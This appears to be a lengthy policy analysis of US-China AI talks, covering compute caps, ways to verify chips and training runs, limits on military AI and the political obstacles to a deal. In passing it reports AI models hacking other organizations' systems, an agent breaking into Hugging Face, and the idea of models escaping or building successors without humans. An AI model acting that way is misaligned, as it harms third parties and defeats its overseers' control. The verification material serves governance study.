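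The two governments are far apart on a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on September 8. The Center for American Progress notes that this could mean Washington would reconsider if China cooperated, or simply that it would not reconsider. Later statements by Trump and Bessent fit the second reading better. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

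Xi talks about AI risk more readily, but he has not offered to slow down. The think tank suggests the Communist Party has its own reasons to be interested in limits, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule, and because it probably fears an American company's mistake more than a Chinese one's. But Xi told Biden in Lima that China's "development right" was one of four red lines the United States must not challenge. A limit that China saw as an American attempt to hold it back would cross that line.

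Much depends on whether the limit is a cap or a slower pace. Suppose both countries agreed to stop at the level of today's best American models. At their recent average lag, Chinese companies would reach that level in about seven months, and the American lead would then be gone. Suppose instead that both halved their speed. The difference in capability would stay the same, but China would now need 14 months to cover it. A cap therefore favors China, and an equal slowdown favors the United States. (This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which is only partly true.)

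Proposals to cap computing power can be very strict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 20 times that many. Both countries would have to give up models that businesses and government agencies now use every day, or at least stop building more like them. The United States would also lose much of the value of its huge data centers.

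Countries have occasionally accepted arms limits that kept them behind their rivals. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. Japan saved a great deal of money, but many of its naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 the government announced it would leave the treaty. China would have similar reasons to resent permanent second place in AI, and it expects to make more of its own chips.

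A temporary stop after a serious incident might be easier to accept than a general slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models in July 2026, after disclosing that internal models had hacked other organizations' systems, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Washington and Beijing could each promise to require a similar pause from any company whose model escaped and broke into foreign systems. American companies would probably be affected first, given these incidents. But a stop of a few weeks would use up only a small part of a seven-month lead, and Chinese developers would face the same rule. The two governments would still have to agree on what counts as an escape and how each would verify that the other's companies had stopped.

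## Could each side check that the other was complying?

The United States and China could probably each find a very large secret data center on the other's territory. They cannot yet prove to each other what a known data center has computed, although researchers have designs for doing so. Limits on military AI would be even harder to verify, because inspectors cannot tell from examining a drone or a command post whether people will make the decisions once fighting starts.

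### The price of being inspected

A government could prove that it was keeping almost any agreement by letting its rival look everywhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states seldom do this, even though arming is so expensive. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs inspections that make cheating easy enough to detect without making the inspected state much easier to defeat. If no form of inspection can do both, the two states will keep arming, even though both would prefer a deal.

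Coe and Vaynman model this mathematically. One state can arm in secret, and its rival rewards it for not doing so. In each period, a secret program succeeds with probability λ, and success exposes it. If it does not succeed, the rival detects it with probability τ. A cheater is therefore exposed, and loses its reward, with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 10 percent and spies alone would detect 20 percent of unfinished programs, the cheater has a 28 percent chance of exposure. Inspectors who raised τ to 90 percent would increase that chance to 91 percent, but they would also weaken the inspected state in any later war. In the model, the two states can also reach a deal without inspections if cheating would gain a state little or spies would probably detect it.

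The treaties that limited battleships between the world wars needed no inspectors, because spies could watch the ships being built. Talks on limiting armies and air forces failed, partly because Britain did not want inspectors to discover how weak its defenses were.

The consequences were worse in Iraq, which dismantled its banned weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected him personally, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. The United States or China could just as easily misread the other's refusal to open a data center.

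Narrower inspections can help. While negotiating the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, American officials proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that the United States could not accept them itself. They later devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Many proposals for AI are likewise designed to answer one question and hide everything else.

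Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside. American companies announce their data centers, apply for building permits and report to shareholders. Less of this information is public in China, so the United States would need inspections more, and China would have more to lose by allowing them. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar disagreement over inspections.

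### Technologies that look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies and found that two properties matter for arms control. One is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, because inspecting a widely used technology can also reveal many other things.

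Arms control fares worst when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships. Uranium enrichment is harder to classify, because a plant that supplies power stations can also make material for bombs. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about the rest of a country's military.

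In the 1970s, the United States sought a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but compliance would have been hard to check. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon, but they struggled to find a way to prove it. They also worried that the Soviets would hide weapons on ordinary satellites. Inspectors could have checked, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

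Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. They expect attempts to control military AI to fail and suggest regulating what states do with the technology instead of what they possess. Their argument is persuasive for military software but less so for a cap on the size of training runs, because a cap on every large run would not require anyone to tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the wars, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones. Such a ban would have hurt the civilian economy, as would a strict cap on training.

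In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is more hopeful about checking AI development that depends on thousands of specialized chips. Baker concludes that governments managed comparable problems with nuclear weapons, but that they would need to start preparing long before they signed an AI agreement. They would have to develop ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and start a partial verification system that they could expand quickly.

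### Counting and locating chips

To check compliance with a cap on training, each government would have to know where the other's AI chips were. A registry could track every new chip from the factory to a data center and record whenever an owner sold or scrapped it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think tracking the most advanced chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. But this approach gives Washington less assurance about chips that China makes itself than about those from American and allied suppliers. As Huawei's output grows, American officials would increasingly need access to Chinese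 production records and factories.

A new registry would also miss chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest using customs and bank records to look for missing hardware. An unexplained surge in chip imports could point to a secret data center, but customs records would not show chips made and used in the same country. Buyers could also hide behind shell companies.

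A registry entry shows where a chip should be. A server at a known location can check where the chip really is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret digital key. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have delayed it. The test can confirm that a chip is in an approved region, but it cannot find a chip that has stopped replying.

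Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. They put the cost of a server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for a large chipmaker. Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a 2026 paper, describes a test of whether signal delays could rule out false claims about the location of a rented cloud chip. One of the 169 probes that replied seemed to do so impossibly fast because its registered location was wrong. The researchers could discard that probe because the others agreed, but the error shows that the timing servers need checking too.

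*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that the technique would take two to four years to set up. It also depends on the security of the keys, because anyone who extracted one could answer from somewhere else. The technique is fairly imprecise, but that may suit a government that doesn't want its rival to know exactly where its data centers are, since they could become targets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes a secure device that could confirm that a chip was in an allowed area without revealing where.

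### Finding hidden data centers

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a big data center needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how easy these would be to spot at different sizes.

| H100-equivalent chips | Approximate power | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
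| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of satellite detection in which a computer program found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources. But nobody was trying to hide the data centers in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government concealed a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

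Electricity records could expose a data center whose cooling equipment was out of view. Data centers use power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have a similar pattern, so investigators would need other evidence to tell them apart. A foreign government would need spies or the local utility's cooperation to see the records. Wasil and colleagues point out that a data center inside a power plant might not show up in the records.

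### Checking what known chips did

Knowing that a company has 100,000 chips does not show whether they spent the past six months answering customers' questions or training a banned model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip records a short code, called a hash, calculated from the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The hash does not reveal the weights, but different weights would almost certainly produce a different one.
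2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their hashes. The developer must show which training run produced each one, and the two sides repeat parts of that run to test whether the record is genuine.

The inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a fraction q of the chips took part in a banned run, and inspectors examined n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If 1 percent of the chips were involved, checking 230 would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding one.

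Shavit's full calculation also accounts for how often the chips save hashes. Finding a run of around 10²⁵ operations among 10 million fast chips would take about 232,000 checks a year, or roughly 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. Larger runs need far fewer checks. By the same formula, about 1,500 checks a year among 20 million H100s would probably catch a run that reached 2 × 10²⁷ operations, twice the limit in this example.

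These figures apply only to chips that inspectors know about and whose records are accurate. Shavit acknowledged that many older chips lack the necessary security features and that someone with unlimited access to a chip can tamper with it. Inspectors might see physical signs of tampering, which is one reason for examining chips in person.

Monitoring equipment outside the chips could provide separate evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps that would record the data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure the chips' power use. Investigators could compare both with the work a company had declared. If the declared work accounted for only half the electricity, the company would have to explain the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes recording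 all data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The method would not reveal chips at undeclared sites.

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas into six layers of verification:

- security features inside chips
- taps on the connections between chips
- power meters and other sensors
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could in principle expose cheating on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. But the researchers found that a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers solve several hard problems. These include building enclosures that reveal tampering and proving that a manufacturer has not hidden a function in a chip.

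The last problem, which is political as well as technical, is that an American device inside a Chinese data center would raise security suspicions, as would a Chinese device inside an American one. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, including the possibility that someone could track them or shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had such functions. To trust a device, both governments would need to examine its design and take apart finished units picked at random.

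### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors, unlike a registry, can test whether machines are real, but they need to be careful. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers in place of servers that had already left, and that one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works and examine its labels for tampering.

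They also suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Removing a chip is not very disruptive, since data centers already replace faulty ones. Under a US-China agreement, owners could remove any storage and then send the chips to a neutral site. This would keep foreign inspectors out of buildings that hold valuable models and customers' data, but they would learn little about other chips in the building that were missing from the registry.

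Live video would be cheaper. The inspector could tell staff which server to open, which would make it harder to use old footage, but AI-generated video is a growing risk. The method has a good precedent in the tamper-resistant cameras that the IAEA has long used to watch nuclear material. But in the 1980s the agency concentrated on declared sites in Iraq and missed a secret weapons program, and it now also considers wider evidence about a country's nuclear activities.

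Insiders can reveal things that outsiders would never think to look for. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons program until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. It paid three people a total of $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch.

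That model would not transfer easily to a secret government project. An engineer in either country who reported one to the other government could be prosecuted for espionage. Regular private interviews with an agreed international body would offer more protection, if both governments allowed them. Baker and colleagues think staff-based methods could begin quickly because they need little new technology. How well these methods worked would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal they were.

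### How long would a secret training run take?

Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. That limit is about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train GPT-5.

Suppose a government hides 100,000 chips. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an H100, and does useful work 40 percent of the time. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would reach the cap in about 290 days. They would need around 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes use. A run on 10,000 chips would need about 10 megawatts, near the limit of what the satellite test could detect, but it would take about eight years.

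An eight-year run would make little sense, because a rival that started later with better chips and methods would finish first. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that, at the current pace of progress, the longest run worth attempting is about four and a half months. A strict agreement would slow progress and extend that limit to about two years. A cheater would then need roughly 39,000 hidden chips to reach 10²⁷ operations within the limit.

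But better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap. Rahman uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁷ operations today.

| Hidden chips | Approximate power | Starting today | Starting in two years | Starting in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
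| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 290 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 8 years | 320 days | 36 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 79 years | 9 years | 1 year |

By the fourth year, a site with cooling equipment like a hospital's could do in a year the same computation that would take 100,000 chips most of a year today. To keep the same capability out of reach, the two governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than GPT-4 is estimated to have used, so the cap would affect many more companies, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

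The table assumes that research continues at its recent pace. For a strict agreement, Rahman instead assumes efficiency gains of 50 percent a year. Even then, by the fourth year, 10,000 chips could do the job in about a year and a half. Governments could also restrict research into better algorithms, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper, lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a rule. But research leaves less physical evidence than a data center, and a government would have to watch scientists as well as machines.

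The calculation also assumes that all the hidden chips are in one place. Rahman found that developers could divide large training runs among many smaller sites, which would make satellite and power monitoring less useful. Chip registries and whistleblowers would then matter more, because the project would still need many chips and people who knew about them.

A cap on training also leaves other ways to get a powerful model. Either country could steal the weights of a model its rival trained before the agreement, and Shavit notes that nobody can detect the copying of weights. Still, a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ operations looks at least partly checkable at today's efficiency, because a government that wanted to cheat quickly would need a site big enough for its rival to have a good chance of finding it. That would remain true for a few years, unless algorithms improved even faster.

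### Why military AI is harder to check

The same drone, with the same airframe, camera, radio and onboard computer, could either ask its operator before firing or choose its own targets. The difference may be one software setting, which the drone's owner could change the day after an inspector saw that it required operator approval. Counting drones or photographing them from space would not reveal the setting.

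Reading the software would not prove compliance either. A military may want the drone to wait for an operator's approval while its radio works and to act without it when an enemy jams the signal. The code would contain both options, and commanders would decide in wartime which one to use. Even an operator who had to approve every shot might have two seconds to do so and accept whatever the computer recommended. A record of the button press would show that a person was involved, but not that the person had made a real decision.

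Inspection would also expose what militaries most want to hide. An inspector who could read a drone's targeting software might learn how to fool it. Monitoring large data centers would help little, because Baker and colleagues note that many narrow military uses need only small models. They designed their six layers for activities that use thousands of chips over several months.

Some rules are easier to check because they concern behavior that the other side can see. If the two navies agreed on a minimum distance between drones and warships, each could use its own radar to check whether the other kept to it. Such a rule fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate actions, although they acknowledge that a violation may cause harm before the other state discovers it.

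The two militaries could also adapt Shavit's use of hashes. Each could store its drones' records and give the other a daily hash of them. If a drone hit a ship, its owner could release the relevant records, and the other side could confirm that nobody had altered them since it received the hash. This might help to show that a collision was a malfunction. But the owner could have falsified the records before creating the hash, and it might refuse to release them if they showed that a commander was to blame.

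Human control of nuclear weapons would be the hardest pledge to inspect. Each country's experts would have to study how the other sends launch orders, and neither government would allow this because the information could help an enemy disable its forces. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that the pledge could survive without inspections, because neither leadership has much to gain by giving up control. A promise to keep human operators in charge of drones would be less likely to last. Jamming would give each side a strong reason to break the promise in wartime, and the other side might never be able to prove that it had.

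## What obstacles could end the new dialogue?

The AI Dialogue could end if one government walks out, most likely over Taiwan or trade, or if the talks lapse because nobody on either side has the job of continuing them. Disputes over chips, distillation and access to American models get more attention, but in 2026 they narrowed the agenda without stopping the talks.

### Who can test models and who can decide

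In July 2026 Asia Society argued that weak institutions could hold the dialogue back even if both presidents wanted it to succeed. In both governments, the people who can test frontier models have little authority, and those with authority lack the expertise. Xiao uses the term "expertise-authority gap" mainly for the divide between officials and outside experts, but Asia Society also finds the gap between agencies.

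No single agency in the United States or China can do all five things that serious negotiation about frontier models requires: test the models, judge the danger to national security, weigh the effect on industry, conduct the diplomacy and get a decision from top leaders.

| Body | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Leadership of the talks and access to Trump | Experience with AI, and enough staff |
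| CAISI | Most of the US government's skill at testing frontier models | Power to block a release |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | A White House role in AI security policy | Expertise beyond defending networks |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Expertise in AI and hacking, and great influence | A natural place in talks with a country it spies on |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | The job of representing China in AI diplomacy | Technical staff, and the rank to direct other ministries |
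| Cyberspace Administration of China | Power to require security assessments of AI services | A specialist focus on frontier risks |
| CnAISDA | Members that include leading Chinese safety researchers | Official authority; the network itself tests nothing |
| Chinese military | Its own system for tracking commercial AI | Close ties to the diplomats who would negotiate |

Bessent leads the AI talks for the United States because they grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already put him in charge of. Five leading American developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary.

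CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, to replace him. In June, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while agencies carried out Trump's executive order on frontier models. The pause was either short or incomplete, since CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

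The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has tried to take the lead on frontier models. His office had a large part in drafting the June order, which sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. But hacking is only one of the dangers the two countries might discuss. The most experienced testers for nuclear and radiological risks work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department. They have been evaluating Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

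In China, the Cyberspace Administration has the clearest power over AI companies, but it mainly regulates online information. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, helps oversee the system above the agency, so its warnings could reach Xi quickly. The Foreign Ministry lacks comparable influence over other ministries and depends on outside experts, especially at Tsinghua University.

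Vice Premier He Lifeng, who met Bessent in New York, has more influence. He oversees trade talks with the United States, and his allies hold posts in the economic planning agency. But he cannot make commitments for the military or the security services, and some of the officials who shape Xi's view of AI may never meet an American negotiator.

CnAISDA is an awkward partner for CAISI because it is a network of institutes, several of which test models separately. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025. Asia Society thinks the dialogue could push China to concentrate its testing in a few stronger institutes. It also urges American officials to get to know China's safety researchers, whom they have largely ignored.

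The paper predicts that the talks will take at least one to two years to make progress and suggests working at several levels. Technical bodies would compare tests while diplomats and security officials supervised them. The two sides would start with dangers that both already recognize, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Biological and nuclear risks may be easier to begin with than hacking, because American officials accuse China of breaking into US infrastructure and would hesitate to discuss their own defenses.

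American officials had hoped to narrow the gap before Xi's September visit. They wanted a joint working group of people with both technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Instead, after many delays, Bessent and He fitted AI into trade talks. By early December neither government had publicly announced such a group.

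Bessent's authority has grown since then. In November, the Commerce Department issued new chip controls that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who leads the AI talks, therefore now has strong influence over the controls that China most wants to discuss, but the Treasury still lacks technical staff.

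Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on this gap. The American election explains the timing at least as well, but testers with permanent jobs on both sides might have stayed in touch after it. Ministers can meet and name emergency contacts despite the gap, but it would matter much more if they tried to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release, because that requires people who can design the tests and a government that will act on the results.

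### Chips and the charge of holding China back

China's complaint about export controls has outlasted two American administrations. China says the United States stretches "national security" to cover ordinary business and uses the controls to suppress Chinese industry. The United States replies that selling China advanced chips would strengthen China's military and give away the largest American advantage in AI.

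Some Americans now also defend the controls on safety grounds. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the US research firm Rhodium Group, lays out the argument. AI models may soon be able to build their own successors without human help, which could be dangerous and could give the first country to achieve it a decisive lead. The United States should therefore slow its own development, but it can safely do so only if China slows down too, which tighter chip controls would ensure.

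Supporting tighter export controls puts American safety advocates in a difficult position with Beijing. Anthropic has called for both a slower pace of AI development and tighter controls, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that "safety" means China stopping first. The two positions are still consistent, because a slowdown by one country alone might only give the other the lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, leads the opponents of tighter controls, who expect them to make China self-sufficient sooner.

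Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives a Chinese view of the dispute and calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. By that standard, the record of early 2026 is mixed. During the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip, to around ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to 75,000, but Nvidia had not delivered any by late May.

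Trump said China had chosen not to buy the chips because it wanted to develop its own. The Fudan commentary blames the American terms. Under a January rule, the US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Both explanations are probably partly true. China wants its own chip industry, and few governments would want a rival to handle hardware bound for their data centers.

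Chinese companies had been getting around the ban on chip sales by renting American chips in foreign data centers. The clearest test of the dialogue came on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when the Commerce Department filed a rule to stop this. The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling.

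Beijing responded the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

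Washington did persist, and the rule took effect on November 19, the day of the summit, but the presidents still met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and briefly hugging.

In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The United States did the opposite, and the summit was not cancelled. It is unclear whether the rule prevented a working session on AI, because no public report confirms that one took place in November. Xiao's advice is still sensible, because officials angry about a new rule will spend their time discussing it.

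The controls may tighten or loosen. Rhodium Group compared two policies by estimating the ratio of U.S. AI computing power to what Chinese firms could use under each.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China makes few chips | Gap in 2030 if China makes many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

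China would be about as far behind the United States in 2030 with loose export controls and weak domestic chip production as with strict controls and strong production. Its own chip production could therefore matter as much as any concession from Washington, which makes China less likely to abandon the talks over chips alone. Rhodium expects a muddled policy between loose and strict controls, partly because American officials fear Chinese retaliation. Chips would then remain a recurring complaint, and the talks would probably exclude limits on computing power, which China would see as another export control.

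### Distillation

The United States has its own grievance. On September 8, 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models through distillation. The agencies said this was probably happening with "Chinese government awareness", Lim and Kok reported. China called the accusation "groundless".

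The remark about the government is the most damaging part for diplomacy. Washington could ask Beijing to help stop companies that were acting alone, but if Chinese officials knew and did nothing, the Americans would be asking for help from people they already suspect. The advisory also made the NSA, one of the few US agencies with real expertise in AI, an accuser of Chinese companies less than two weeks before the New York talks.

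Developers often use distillation on their own models. American companies object to rivals distilling American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals from doing so in their terms of service.

The dispute has already led to threats. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Bessent suggested sanctioning Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards. Sanctions would make it harder for technical meetings to include those companies' engineers, who know more about Chinese frontier models than any ministry does.

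Even so, Bessent and He met 12 days after the advisory, and by the end of that week Trump and Xi had agreed to set up the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that future meetings could take up distillation. Until they do, distillation will probably limit what Americans share, because a company that explains in detail how it detects misuse of its model may also help a competitor avoid detection.

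### Access to American models

Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society warns that in Washington this argument can sound like a demand for sensitive technology.

The researchers' complaint is partly fair, because anyone can download and examine a Chinese open-weight model, while the leading American developers keep their best models' weights private. Xiao says an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. But Chinese companies released their models as a business choice, which doesn't oblige American companies to do the same. Weights that left an American company could end up in Chinese military systems.

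Washington has also restricted access for countries other than China. In June, it used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 because it feared adversaries would bypass the model's safeguards. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, later defended such brief restrictions as a way to protect infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). The administration would find it very hard to justify special access for Beijing after shutting out its allies, even for a few weeks.

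China may become less open as well. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering its own controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Chinese suspicion of foreign models is also growing. A Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned employees from using the model at work.

This dispute rules out joint testing of unreleased models for now. The two sides could still share testing methods. The Straits Times reported in November that the plan for the dialogue included such sharing.

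### Taiwan and the trade truce

Taiwan is more dangerous to the dialogue because it could make China refuse to meet. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists it among the difficult questions that the September summit left unresolved. China claims the island as its territory and has often suspended talks over American support for it, as it did with military channels in 2022. In Beijing's view, continuing to meet as normal after an arms sale or a high-level visit would signal acceptance. Washington answers that countries most need crisis channels when relations are bad, so neither side should use them as a reward.

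China has not yet suspended AI talks over Taiwan. It suspended nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan in July 2024 but still endorsed a second round of AI talks the following month. However, Taiwan has disrupted civilian talks before. China suspended climate talks over it in August 2022 and resumed them about three months later. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to the Geneva meeting with its approach to climate talks, which it treated partly as a way to steady the wider relationship.

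China did not include trade among the talks it cut off in 2022. That may offer the AI Dialogue some protection now that Bessent and He run it, because Beijing has strong economic reasons to keep the trade channel open.

The arrangement also ties AI to the trade truce. In September the two sides extended the truce by only two months beyond its November expiry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). American officials complained that China was behind on farm purchases and rare earth deliveries. If the truce collapsed, Bessent and He would probably still meet, as they did repeatedly during the 2025 tariff fight. But they held no AI talks that year, and in another trade war they could easily drop the subject again.

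Moving the AI talks to a separate group of officials would protect them from trade disputes, but might leave them more exposed to a quarrel over Taiwan. As a simpler precaution, both governments could promise to keep the incident channel staffed even if they suspended the dialogue. Neither has publicly made that promise.

### Congress and the White House

Congress can limit what a president offers China, though it cannot easily stop him from talking. In spring 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. Democrats swept the midterm elections on November 3, so the Congress that meets in January 2027 will have more reason to investigate Trump's dealings with Beijing.

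It already has a case to examine. In November, Jensen Huang lost his job at Nvidia for 11 days after leaks about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department was then reported to have paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23, after the scandal broke.

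Nvidia's board took Huang back after hearing from senior US officials, and Trump said he had "felt very strongly" about it. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Huang told Congress at the start of December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. It estimates that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Lawmakers are now likely to treat any easing of chip controls as a favor to Nvidia or to Xi, even if Bessent gets something useful in return.

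Congress could also interfere with the talks more directly. In 2011 it barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. Government auditors found that the science office had broken the ban by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use the budget to block the president's diplomacy. A similar ban on CAISI would still allow Bessent to take part in the talks but could exclude his best technical advisers.

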